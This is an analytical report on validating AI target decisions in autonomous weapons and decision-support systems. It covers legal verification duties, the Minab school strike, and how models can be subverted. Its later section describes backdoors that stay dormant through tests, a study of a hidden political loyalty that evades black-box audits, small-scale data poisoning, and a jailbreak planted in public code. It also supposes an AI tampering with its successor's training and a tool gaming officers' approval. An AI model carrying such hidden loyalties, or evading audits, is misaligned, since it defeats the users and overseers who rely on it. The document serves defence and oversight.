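# Validating AI decisions in autonomous weapons: what a check would have to verify

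## AI decisions in weapons and what validating one means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons are older than the current wave of AI. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from incoming missiles, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it since. Aurel Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such systems have so far mostly fired at missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is now widening the range of targets and of places where these weapons are used.

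Militaries also use AI in decision-support systems, software separate from any weapon that proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide. The US military uses one, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in every regional command, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, about forty an hour, while using AI tools to manage the data.

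Software in either role can be wrong, and an enemy can deceive it with a decoy. Someone with access can also subvert it, which means deliberately changing it without authority so that it serves someone other than its lawful users. Validating an AI decision means finding out whether the decision is sound before the weapon strikes, using a method that works in all of these cases. "Decision" is used loosely here for a model's output, such as a label on a vehicle, that leads to an attack if nothing intervenes.

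### The steps of an attack

Militaries call the sequence of actions that ends in an attack a "kill chain" or a "detect-to-engage" sequence, according to the think tank CNAS (2021). The US Air Force's version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The attacker finds an object, identifies and locates it, tracks it, decides whether to attack, strikes, and then assesses the damage. The list began as a slogan in 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, the service's chief of staff, declared that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

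AI is especially well suited to finding targets, because this means correlating more intelligence than analysts can read. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses computer vision to annotate drone video and satellite images for analysts. To identify a target, software compares a candidate's signature with the features of a known category. Sari notes that Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-references phone, image and location data before it raises an alert, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone number is at a particular address.

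The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, in an edition since revised, distinguishes a target's physical characteristics from its functional ones. Physical characteristics are those a sensor can detect. Functional characteristics describe what the target does, which people usually have to infer because they can seldom observe it directly. An image-recognition model can identify a target only by its physical characteristics. It can label a truck with a radar dish on the roof, but that label doesn't establish whether the radar is guiding missiles at anyone.

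The decision to attack involves several steps. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff list candidate targets, check the quality of the intelligence behind each, review whether each is lawful to attack, rank those that remain and send an approved list to the units that will strike. Those units must then positively identify the target before they fire. When a target is found too late for this process, staff apply the same criteria more quickly and in less detail. AI tools help at many points, but none automates the whole process, and judging whether an intelligence source is credible has proved hard to automate at all. Sari adds that in some cases the tools may leave the operator with little to do except confirm.

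An autonomous weapon takes over the last part of the sequence. The standard example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds a target). Its operators launch it into a chosen area, where it searches for radar signals and compares each with a library of hostile ones. It attacks a match without further human confirmation, so the match replaces the validation and approval done at headquarters.

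Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, distinguish three activities in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*. The decision to start an operation comes first, followed by the targeting process, where decision-support systems are used, and then the use of a particular weapon. They also note that a weapon needs a narrow model with a clearly defined task, and that the use of a large language model on board is so far unclear.

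It is uncertain how far weapons have gone beyond the Harpy. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, select and strike targets with no operator involved, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande judge that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. The evidence is much firmer for weapons that search for targets in a category people chose beforehand, as the Harpy was doing in the early 1990s.

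### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US definition comes from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version's "human operator" had become "operator", but the change matters little because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

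This definition classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the targets and the weapon may do the rest (a human "in the loop"). With an operator-supervised weapon, the machine selects the targets and a person can step in to stop it ("on the loop"); the directive counts this as a kind of autonomous weapon. If no person has either role, the human is "out of the loop".

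Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends on what it means for a person to have selected a target. Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may choose either an individual target or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous when its operator sends it after one formation and autonomous when the order is to hit any tank of that model.

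The line between human and machine target selection can be hard to draw. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person still selected them. Whether a person makes the decision also depends on policy as much as on engineering. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator had to make the final decision on each target.

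Bondar and Mande think the definition should also cover software that never leaves headquarters, because targets are increasingly chosen there. Horowitz and Kahn hold that decision-support systems are not weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but no replacement text appears to have become public by early December.

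Agreeing to call a planning tool a weapon would not make it easier to catch an error that sends a weapon to the wrong place. But the label does determine which rules apply. The 2023 directive exempts systems that are not weapon systems, so its testing requirements do not cover a planning tool.

### An invented attack

An invented attack that involves both kinds of AI will serve as the example throughout. A planning tool processes recent intelligence and proposes a 10 km by 10 km search area. An officer approves the area and orders the launch of a loitering munition. For forty minutes, the munition searches the area for air-defence radar vehicles. Its recognition model, a neural network trained on pictures of vehicles, labels an object in its camera's view as a match. In the basic version of the example, the munition then dives without anyone confirming the label.

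Under Directive 3000.09 this munition is an autonomous weapon, because the officer specified a class of target, "air-defence radar vehicles". If the officer had picked out three particular vehicles from a photograph taken that morning, the same munition would have counted as semi-autonomous. The planning tool is a decision-support system in either case.

The strike depends on two AI outputs: the square on the map and the label on the vehicle. They are connected because the choice of square determines what the recognition model has to classify, and a model that performs well over one square can do badly over another.

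### Verification, validation and authorisation

Verification shows that a system meets its written specification, while validation shows that it is fit for its real use. Suppose the specification requires the munition's model to recognise 95 out of 100 radar vehicles in daylight pictures. If the model does this in testing, the munition passes verification. It may still fail validation if the real search area is full of snow, camouflage nets and civilian lorries with satellite dishes that the specification didn't mention. The Department of Defense's directive requires both verification and validation but doesn't define them, so the definitions here are the common engineering ones.

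"Validate" and "verify" cause confusion because in engineering they refer to checking a machine, while in targeting they refer to checking a target. NATO staff "validate" a target when they review whether it is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to "verify" that the target is a military objective.

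Testing means running the system under chosen conditions and recording what happens. It provides evidence for both verification and validation, in the form of rates across many runs. A check on a single decision concerns one case, such as a particular vehicle on a particular afternoon, and a system with good rates can still decide that case badly.

Suppose the search area holds 2 real radar vehicles and 400 other vehicles. In tests, the model recognised 95% of radar vehicles and mistook 1% of other vehicles for them. If the munition's camera passes over everything once and the test rates hold, we would expect 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 correct detections and 0.01 × 400 = 4 false ones. The share of detections that are correct is 1.9 / 5.9, or about one in three. If the planning tool instead places the search area over a town with 4,000 other vehicles, the same model with the same error rates would produce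 40 false detections, and the share that are correct would fall below one in twenty.

Human authorisation is permission from a person with the authority to give it. It settles who answers for the attack, but it is not in itself evidence about the target. An officer who approves an attack after only reading "radar vehicle, 97%" on a screen adds no information about whether the vehicle was identified correctly. If the officer looks at other intelligence first, the authorisation also includes a check.

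Validating a single AI decision means establishing that one output is good enough to act on in the circumstances of one attack. The validation layer is everything outside the model that must confirm the decision before it takes effect, such as a second sensor, a program that enforces written rules, or a person.

### When a check is meaningful

Adding a step to a procedure and calling it a check is easy, so this report proposes the following five conditions for calling a check meaningful. Some have counterparts in Directive 3000.09, but the list has no official standing.

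1. The check rests on grounds that the model did not supply. A second program that reads the recognition model's confidence score and approves anything above 90% fails here, because a deceived or subverted model can produce a high score too. A receiver that picks up the vehicle's radar signal would be a different ground. Separate equipment is not always enough: if the makers of two recognition programs trained both on the same mislabelled photographs, both can make the same mistake.

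2. The check can stop the attack. Someone or something has to be able to keep the munition from diving, and a warning light that leaves the weapon free to strike does not do that.

3. The check acts in time. The munition has forty minutes to search but perhaps only seconds between the label and the dive, and an enemy may be jamming its radio link. The directive contains a related rule: a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or obtain further input from an operator.

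4. Someone has measured how the check performs under deliberate attack. There are two error rates to measure. A wrong release lets through an attack that should have been stopped, and a wrong hold stops one that should have gone ahead. Both can look fine in ordinary trials and get much worse once an opponent sets out to cause them.

5. The check leaves a record that others can examine. For the munition this would include the image, the label, the data behind the search area and the reason the check allowed the strike. Without it, nobody outside the unit can tell a sound approval from a lucky one.

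The fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet, because testers can only try the deceptions they think of, and an enemy has good reason to look for others. The Department of Defense's definition of a weapon "failure" includes decoys, spoofing and enemy infiltration of the supply chain, and the department requires confidence that weapons will work against adversaries who adapt. Under the same definition, minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets. This matters when deciding how strict a check should be, because commanders would switch off a check that prevented wrong releases by stopping every attack.

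## What must be true before an attack goes ahead

A sound attack requires more than a correct label. It depends on several separate claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another. In the invented attack, the munition's model could recognise a radar vehicle perfectly, and the munition could still dive on one parked beside a full bus or in a square that nobody had approved.

### Seven claims

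Most of the claims come from three rules in the law of armed conflict. Distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take practical steps, before and during an attack, to comply with the other two rules. The main text on precautions is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the treaty, but Sari notes that the duty to verify targets is also customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty.

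Before the munition dives, all of the following should be true:

1. Identity: the object in the camera's view is an air-defence radar vehicle and not, say, a lorry with a satellite dish.
2. Status: the object is a lawful target at this moment.
3. Position: the object is where the people who approved the attack believed it to be. For the munition, that means inside the approved square. For a building, it means that the coordinates belong to the building the analysts had in mind.
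4. Recency: the information behind the attack is new enough to rely on.
5. Harm: the expected civilian harm is not excessive.
6. Authority: someone entitled to order this attack did order it.
7. No change: nothing that matters to the other six has changed since anyone last checked.

The requirements to check a target's identity and status come from the principle of distinction. Article 52 of the Protocol defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A retired radar vehicle on display outside a museum would therefore fail the status check, even if it were correctly identified as a radar vehicle, because it no longer contributes to military action.

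The claims about position, recency and the absence of change come from the principle of precaution. Article 57 also obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. The claim about authority comes from the chain of command and the rules of engagement. Article 57 more or less presupposes authority, since it addresses people who "plan or decide upon" an attack. Authority is on the list because a subverted model might pick a target that satisfies the other six claims in an attack that no one ordered.

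### The duty to verify

Article 57 requires those people to "do everything feasible to verify" that their targets are military objectives. One proposal at the conference that drafted the Protocol would have obliged attackers to ensure this, but the British delegation objected that an absolute duty was unrealistic, and the conference settled on feasibility. The duty therefore concerns the attacker's conduct. An attacker who does everything feasible and still hits the wrong building has not breached it, but failing to check may be a breach even if the target turns out to be a military objective. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, which include the danger of sending troops closer to look and the other demands on a limited number of drones.

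Sari divides verification into four steps. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirms that the object about to be hit is that target. Headquarters may do most of this work from a folder of intelligence weeks before a planned strike, so only the last step, positive identification, connects the folder to a real object.

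The duty applies to the particular object, not its class. Agreeing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't help to decide whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. The duty also continues until the strike. The British military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it moves elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, commanders must keep reassessing a target against current intelligence even after it has been put on an approved list.

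States disagree about how sure an attacker has to be. Norway requires that the target be more likely than not a lawful one. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". The United States requires a good-faith belief, which excludes speculation. In the search area with 400 other vehicles, only about one detection in three was correct, so a munition that attacked based on the label alone would fail even the Norwegian test. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the harm a mistake would cause. That approach makes sense legally, but it doesn't give engineers a number to use in a specification.

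The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Sari also disagree about when an attacker must finish verifying. The ICRC, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), holds that people must make the legal determinations and cannot delegate them to a machine. On this view, because nobody intervenes after activation, the user must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active. Sari argues that there is no particular object to assess at activation, so if the law reserved this step to people, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

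Sari seems right that the officer who approves the square cannot vouch for a vehicle the munition has yet to find. But this objection does not defeat the ICRC's practical demand for limits on targets, area and duration, because much less can change in forty minutes over one square than in a day over a whole province. The ICRC also argues that classifying people and objects takes contextual judgement that a general target profile cannot capture. The strength of this argument depends on the target, and it is very strong for a building.

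### Programs, evidence and judgement

The claims differ in what it takes to settle them. A simple program can settle some by comparing records. Others need a new observation of the world, and a few need someone to weigh things that have no common unit. Most of the seven have parts in more than one group:

| Claim | A simple program can settle | Needs fresh evidence | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
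| Identity | | What this object is | |
| Status | Whether it is on the no-strike list | What the building or vehicle is used for today | Whether someone is surrendering |
| Position | Whether the coordinates lie in the approved area | Whether the object is really there | |
| Recency | Whether the last observation is within an age limit | | What the age limit should be |
| Harm | | Who and what is nearby | Whether the harm would be excessive |
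| Authority | Whether the order is valid and covers this attack | | |
| No change | Whether the time window is still open and the order still stands | What a last look before the strike reveals | Whether a change matters |

The checks in the program column are simple. Checking whether a point lies inside a square takes only school geometry, and a digital signature can show that an order came from the right headquarters. A runtime monitor, a separate program that compares a system's actions with written rules while it operates, can enforce all of these limits. A decoy cannot affect the check on the square's boundary, because the program does not use the image. However, the program can only check against records, so if a hospital is missing from the no-strike list, an attack on it passes the no-strike check.

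Age limits on target data have a similar weakness. The date on a database entry may show when a clerk last edited it, even if nobody had looked at the building for years before that. A useful rule has to test the date of the last observation.

How much fresh evidence an attack needs depends on why its target is military. The ICRC says armed forces already use autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. Identifying such an object largely establishes its military status. The Harpy is an especially favourable case because the radar signal it looks for is what makes its target military, and it breaks off the attack if the signal stops. Sari contrasts it with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition. Such a weapon has to use learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant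 ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two match.

A building that is military only because of its use is much harder to verify. Suppose a weapon's matching software gives a 97% probability that it has found the building in the target folder, and one in five entries as old as this one describes a use that has since ended. If the two errors are independent, the chance that the weapon has found a building still in military use is 0.97 × 0.8, or about 78%. Perfect matching software would raise this only to 80%, while a fresh look confirming that the building in the folder is still in military use would raise it to 97%.

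Surrender and proportionality are hard to judge even with good evidence. A picture may clearly show a soldier with raised arms, but someone must still decide whether the soldier is surrendering and therefore protected by law. In a paper for an August meeting of the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) warns that weapons aimed at people could endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants.

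Proportionality also raises a problem of timing, because nobody can compare the harm to civilians with the military advantage before knowing which vehicle the munition will strike and what is around it. Sari identifies three possible solutions. The weapon can send its sensor data to people who make the assessment, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, though few experts think current systems can do this. Or its makers can program it to abort the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

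Requiring the munition to break off its attack replaces a judgement with a stricter rule that a program can apply. If the munition must not dive when a person or a house is within 200 metres, nobody has to decide how many people may be harmed to destroy a radar. However, the rule would also stop many attacks that would have been lawful. It still depends on detecting the people and houses, and Sari doubts that a weapon could avoid every risk to civilian property.

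### A framework for computing the legal tests

*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) is a more ambitious proposal, in which the machine would carry out the comparison. Its framework is based on NATO's targeting procedure and has a separate module for each legal test, so a commander could delegate one test and keep the rest. The commander stays legally responsible whether or not a test is delegated.

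The system first generates the available options, each of which combines a target with a weapon and a way of delivering it. A filter removes options aimed at unlawful targets. The system then predicts the possible results of each remaining option, estimates their probabilities, and scores each result for military advantage and for the well-being of civilians. It multiplies each score by the probability of the result and adds up the products:

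expected score of an option = Σ (probability of a result × score of that result)

The legal tests use these expected scores. One test rejects an option if another offers the same military advantage with less harm, following the rule on choosing between targets in Article 57(3). The proportionality test rejects an option if the ratio of harm to advantage exceeds a fixed limit. Another test identifies the option with the most advantage per unit of harm. Further modules apply the commander's minimum goals and the treaties that restrict particular weapons. The system ranks the options that pass every test by military advantage. If none pass, no available attack is both lawful and useful enough.

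Zurek and colleagues want explicit rules for the legal tests, so that an investigator can later see which tests an option passed and why. Machine learning may handle the earlier stages, such as classifying a situation.

Suppose the munition finds a radar vehicle beside a farmhouse. An attack has a 90% chance of destroying the vehicle, and staff have scored its destruction at 8, so the expected advantage is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. There is a 30% chance that a family is at home, and staff have scored the harm to them at 10, so the expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3. (The framework scores civilian well-being, which falls as harm rises, but this example scores harm directly for simplicity.) The commander has decided that expected harm is excessive if it is more than half the expected advantage, which is 3.6 here, so the attack passes. If staff had scored the same harm at 15, the expected harm would be 4.5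 and the attack would fail.

The program does the arithmetic easily, but the result depends on whether somebody wrote down 10 or 15. Zurek and colleagues say the main difficulty is scoring advantage and harm, and that balancing them is comparatively easy. All commanders would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. They might not agree on whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with guests in it, and the law accepts different answers from reasonable commanders. Whether the scores come from a formula or from a model trained on results that people have rated, people make the judgement in advance, without seeing the farmhouse.

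The sum also depends on the choice of cut-off, because the framework counts only results with a reasonable chance of happening. With a cut-off of 2%, the calculation would leave out a 1% chance that a school bus is passing. If staff had scored that result at 500, including it would have added 5 to the expected harm, enough by itself to stop the attack.

The framework turns a small part of the decision from judgement into programming. Once the scores exist, a program can reject an option that is plainly worse than another, apply the same ratio every time, repeat the tests when new information arrives and keep a record of the result. These are improvements on an unexplained approval. Whether the harm is excessive remains a matter of judgement, because it depends on the scores and the ratio. The framework also doesn't reduce the need for fresh evidence. Zurek and colleagues assume a working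 filter for unlawful targets, but note that in practice it would need sophisticated recognition of objects and situations. If the filter misclassifies a school as a barracks, every later step will use the wrong values for advantage and harm.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the strike happened at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing began, and killed at least 175 people. Other counts are as low as about 150. At least 123 of the dead were children.

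The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had been part of the base before it was fenced off and converted, according to an Associated Press assessment of satellite images and maps in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Commercial satellite images also show damage to a clinic and other buildings nearby. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* describes this damage as a sign of a precision strike on the whole complex, possibly based on outdated information. The school had a website and had been visible online for years, as Reuters showed in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

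The public has only press reports about what happened inside the US military, mostly from unnamed officials. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a military inquiry had found the United States responsible. *Iranian School Appeared on US List of Targets* (Newser, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the school was on an American target list and may have been mistakenly listed as a military site.

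In July, three sources told CNN that officers had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings had reached senior officials, but the targets still went onto the strike list, according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*, which draws on the same CNN report.

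The role of AI is less clear. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played any part, US Central Command declined to comment because of the pending investigation. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites media reports that a US database still listed the building as military and that Palantir's Maven adopted the entry without verification. In September, Bloomberg described an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the administration, summarises Bloomberg's account as saying that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The reports are consistent, but they may share some sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be.

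Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). MyJoyOnline reports that the head of its British business has said militaries decide how to use AI in targeting. By November the company had begun to emphasize protecting civilians, which TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) connects with the political challenge it expects in a divided Washington. The company's denial and the press reports could both be true, because software that accurately passes on an old database entry may be meeting its specification.

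The Pentagon does not appear to have published its findings on the Iran school strike as of early December. Its investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the results on 13 July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In October, Bloomberg learned that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

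If the reports of outdated intelligence are right, several of the seven claims held at Minab. The building was at the recorded coordinates, it was the one in the target record, and the strike was part of an authorised campaign. The claims that failed were that the building was military, that the intelligence was recent, and that nothing had changed since it was gathered. These failures would also have made any estimate of harm wrong, because staff who believed the building was military would not have counted the pupils in it.

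A check on the model alone would have passed this strike. Testers could have confirmed that the software was the approved version, had not been tampered with and reproduced the database entry correctly. They could also have measured its accuracy and found no errors if they took the correct answers from the same database. The computational framework would also have passed the strike, because a target entered as a military building with no civilians inside scores well on every test.

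A crude limit on the age of observations might have stopped the attack. If the building's use was last observed years earlier, a program with a thirty-day limit, for example, would have held the target until someone looked again, and anyone who looked would have had a good chance of finding the school. On a day with 1,000 targets, such a rule could also have held many lawful attacks, and the commanders would have had to accept the delay or find more analysts. The warnings that CNN described could not hold a target, because officers could add it to the strike list without answering them.

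## Ways a model can be subverted, and what records of its origin can rule out

Press reports about Minab point to an old database entry, but a model can also pick the wrong target when all its information is up to date. This error has six possible causes, and a remedy for one often does not fix another.

### Six causes of a wrong target

- Ordinary error: the munition's model labels a lorry with a satellite dish as a radar vehicle, perhaps because its training pictures included few such lorries.
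- Deception of the sensors: the enemy puts an inflatable radar vehicle in a field, and the model labels it as a real one. Nobody has touched the model.
- Backdoor: somebody has built hidden behaviour into the model that appears only when a particular input or condition is present. Until then, the model works normally.
- Secret loyalty: somebody has given the model a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. A planning tool with such a loyalty might steer searches away from the places where that group keeps its radars.
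- Replacement or alteration: a sound model passed its tests, and somebody then changed the file or swapped it for another.
- Accidental goals: training has produced a goal that nobody intended. If developers reward the planning tool whenever officers approve its proposals, it may come to propose squares that officers like rather than squares with radars in them.

Backdoors, secret loyalties and unauthorised replacements count as subversion. Errors and accidental goals don't, since nobody intended them. Deceiving the sensors is deliberate, but it doesn't count either because it leaves the model unchanged. The categories overlap a little, because "replacement" describes how an attacker compromises the system and "backdoor" describes what the model then does. An attacker who replaces the model file will probably use a model with a backdoor.

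Banerjee and Aarne (2026) describe these threats in detail in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They distinguish subversion from sabotage, which only makes a model worse at its job and is fairly easy to notice because the model's scores fall. They count systematic political bias as a mild form of subversion, and evaluators can find it by asking the model enough political questions. Backdoors are harder to find because they can stay dormant throughout an evaluation. One example in the report is a drone that works normally until it detects a certain visual marker on the battlefield, and then malfunctions or fails to engage.

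Banerjee and Aarne regard secret loyalties as the most severe long-term threat. They think a loyalty differs from a backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, since the same tampering could produce a fixed reaction in a simple model and scheming in a capable one. In the invented attack, the munition's model only sorts pictures into categories, so it could carry a backdoor but couldn't work out what would benefit anyone. A planning tool that uses a large language model might be able to. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker, but they expected this to change soon, and models have become much more capable since.

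### How subversion differs from error

Testing works against ordinary errors because they occur independently of the tests. Suppose a model mislabels 1 in 100 vehicles, and testers show it 500. The chance that it makes no mistakes is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the error rate is lower than 1 in 100.

Suppose the model mislabels a vehicle only if its roof carries a certain mark, and none of the 500 test vehicles has it. The model will then get a perfect score, and another 5,000 pictures without the mark would not reveal the fault. Tests can also miss ordinary errors, for instance if no test picture contains snow. But testers can think of snow, and their choice of tests does not affect whether it snows. An attacker chooses the condition that triggers the error, and may do so knowing what the tests contain.

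Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, showed how selective such behaviour can be. They trained language models of three sizes to favour one politician, but only in conversations with users who showed certain views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. On ordinary requests, the trained models' answers were statistically almost the same as those of the originals, so a tester who used only such requests would have had very little to notice.

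Subversion can also concentrate the damage. Ordinary errors that spoil about one attack in a hundred are spread over the whole war, but if every munition carries the same backdoored model, an enemy can make all of them fail on the day when failure would do the most harm.

*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners, offers a rule of thumb for telling an attack from drift, the gradual movement of the real world away from the training data. A slow decline in accuracy probably means drift, while an abrupt, large change suggests an attack. The rule is reasonable as a first alarm, but winter's first snowfall could lower accuracy overnight without an attack, and a backdoor causes no change until the attacker uses it.

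### Who could do it, and where

Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely attackers. States have the motive and the resources, and the main restraint is the risk of being caught. Insiders come next, since they already have access and know where monitoring is weak, though they risk prosecution. Banerjee and Aarne single out company executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as business. Terrorist groups might try, but would probably be limited to crude tampering with public data. Criminal gangs are not on the list because subverting a model pays badly compared with ransomware.

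Those who might subvert a model include other AI systems. A model with an accidental goal might tamper with the training of its successor, and an unintended fault in the first model would then lead to subversion of the second.

In weapons, subversion could also come from the supplier or the user's own leadership. The supplier could be the attacker, or someone else could attack the model through the supplier. The US military increasingly depends on privately developed software that wasn't originally designed for military use, according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*. The user's leadership may be able to order changes that the law does not allow.

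All of these people need a place to make the change, and there are four main ones:

- The training data, such as pictures of vehicles that the munition's maker bought from a contractor.
- The weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. The munition's weights pass from the maker's servers to a depot and then to the weapon.
- Updates, for instance after the enemy repaints its vehicles and the maker retrains the model.
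- A hosted service. If the planning tool runs on a provider's computers, the officers see its answers but not the model.

Attackers can also get in through ordinary software and hardware, as New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and agencies from seven other countries point out in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (2026). The US Army's new command platform alone combines more than 40 applications, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

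An outsider can plant material in public data, but can't control whether it survives the developers' filters or has the intended effect. Data for the later stages of training is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider, who can be more precise. Outsiders have already had some success. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and allowed users to get around the model's safety restrictions.

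### Records of the training data

Provenance checks are meant to guard against such subversion by documenting where a model came from and what has happened to it since. Most use hashes, which are short codes that a standard calculation produces from files. Changing one pixel of a picture changes its hash, and it should be practically impossible to construct a different file with the same hash.

In the NSA's procedure for training data, whoever compiles the collection publishes a hash for each item. The developer recalculates the hash when downloading the item and discards anything that doesn't match. The developer then digitally signs the whole dataset and stores it in a database that only allows additions. Anyone who crops or relabels a picture has to save it as a new entry and sign the change. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails,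 stops the run and looks for the change. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes also entering the hashes in an append-only public log before training starts, so that nobody can alter the record afterwards.

For the munition, these records would rule out someone secretly adding pictures to the collection after the maker had signed it. If somebody later discovered a bad source, the maker could also use the records to find which models were trained on it and recall the munitions that carry them.

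However, a hash can only show whether a file matches an earlier version of itself. NCSC-NZ and its partners note that it cannot reveal changes made before publication. Pages collected automatically from the web may have no trusted original to compare against, and the NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to vet such data not to use it for now.

Someone therefore has to inspect the data itself. Suppose 100 of the munition's 200,000 training pictures are planted, and an inspector examines 2,000 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one planted picture is 1 − 0.9995^2000, or about 63%, and the inspector would still have to recognise it. Random inspection becomes less useful as datasets grow, because the planted share can be tiny. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study by Anthropic researchers in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models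 of very different sizes.

Automatic inspection can do better, at least when the planted material is conspicuous. Lamerton and Roger had a second language model rate how worrying samples of the training conversations were. It identified planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms. But those examples openly encouraged extreme acts. In another experiment that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a model failed to filter out the planted items even though researchers had told it exactly what kind of tampering to look for. A wrongly labelled picture of a lorry is probably closer to the second case, because datasets that nobody has tampered with also contain many wrong labels.

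### Connecting the data to the model

Even perfect records of a dataset don't prove that the developer trained the model on it and on nothing else. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers lacked an efficient way to bind records of the data to the finished model. Training changes the weights at every step, so a verifier has no fixed file to compare with a reference hash, and keeping a full copy from each step would take enormous storage.

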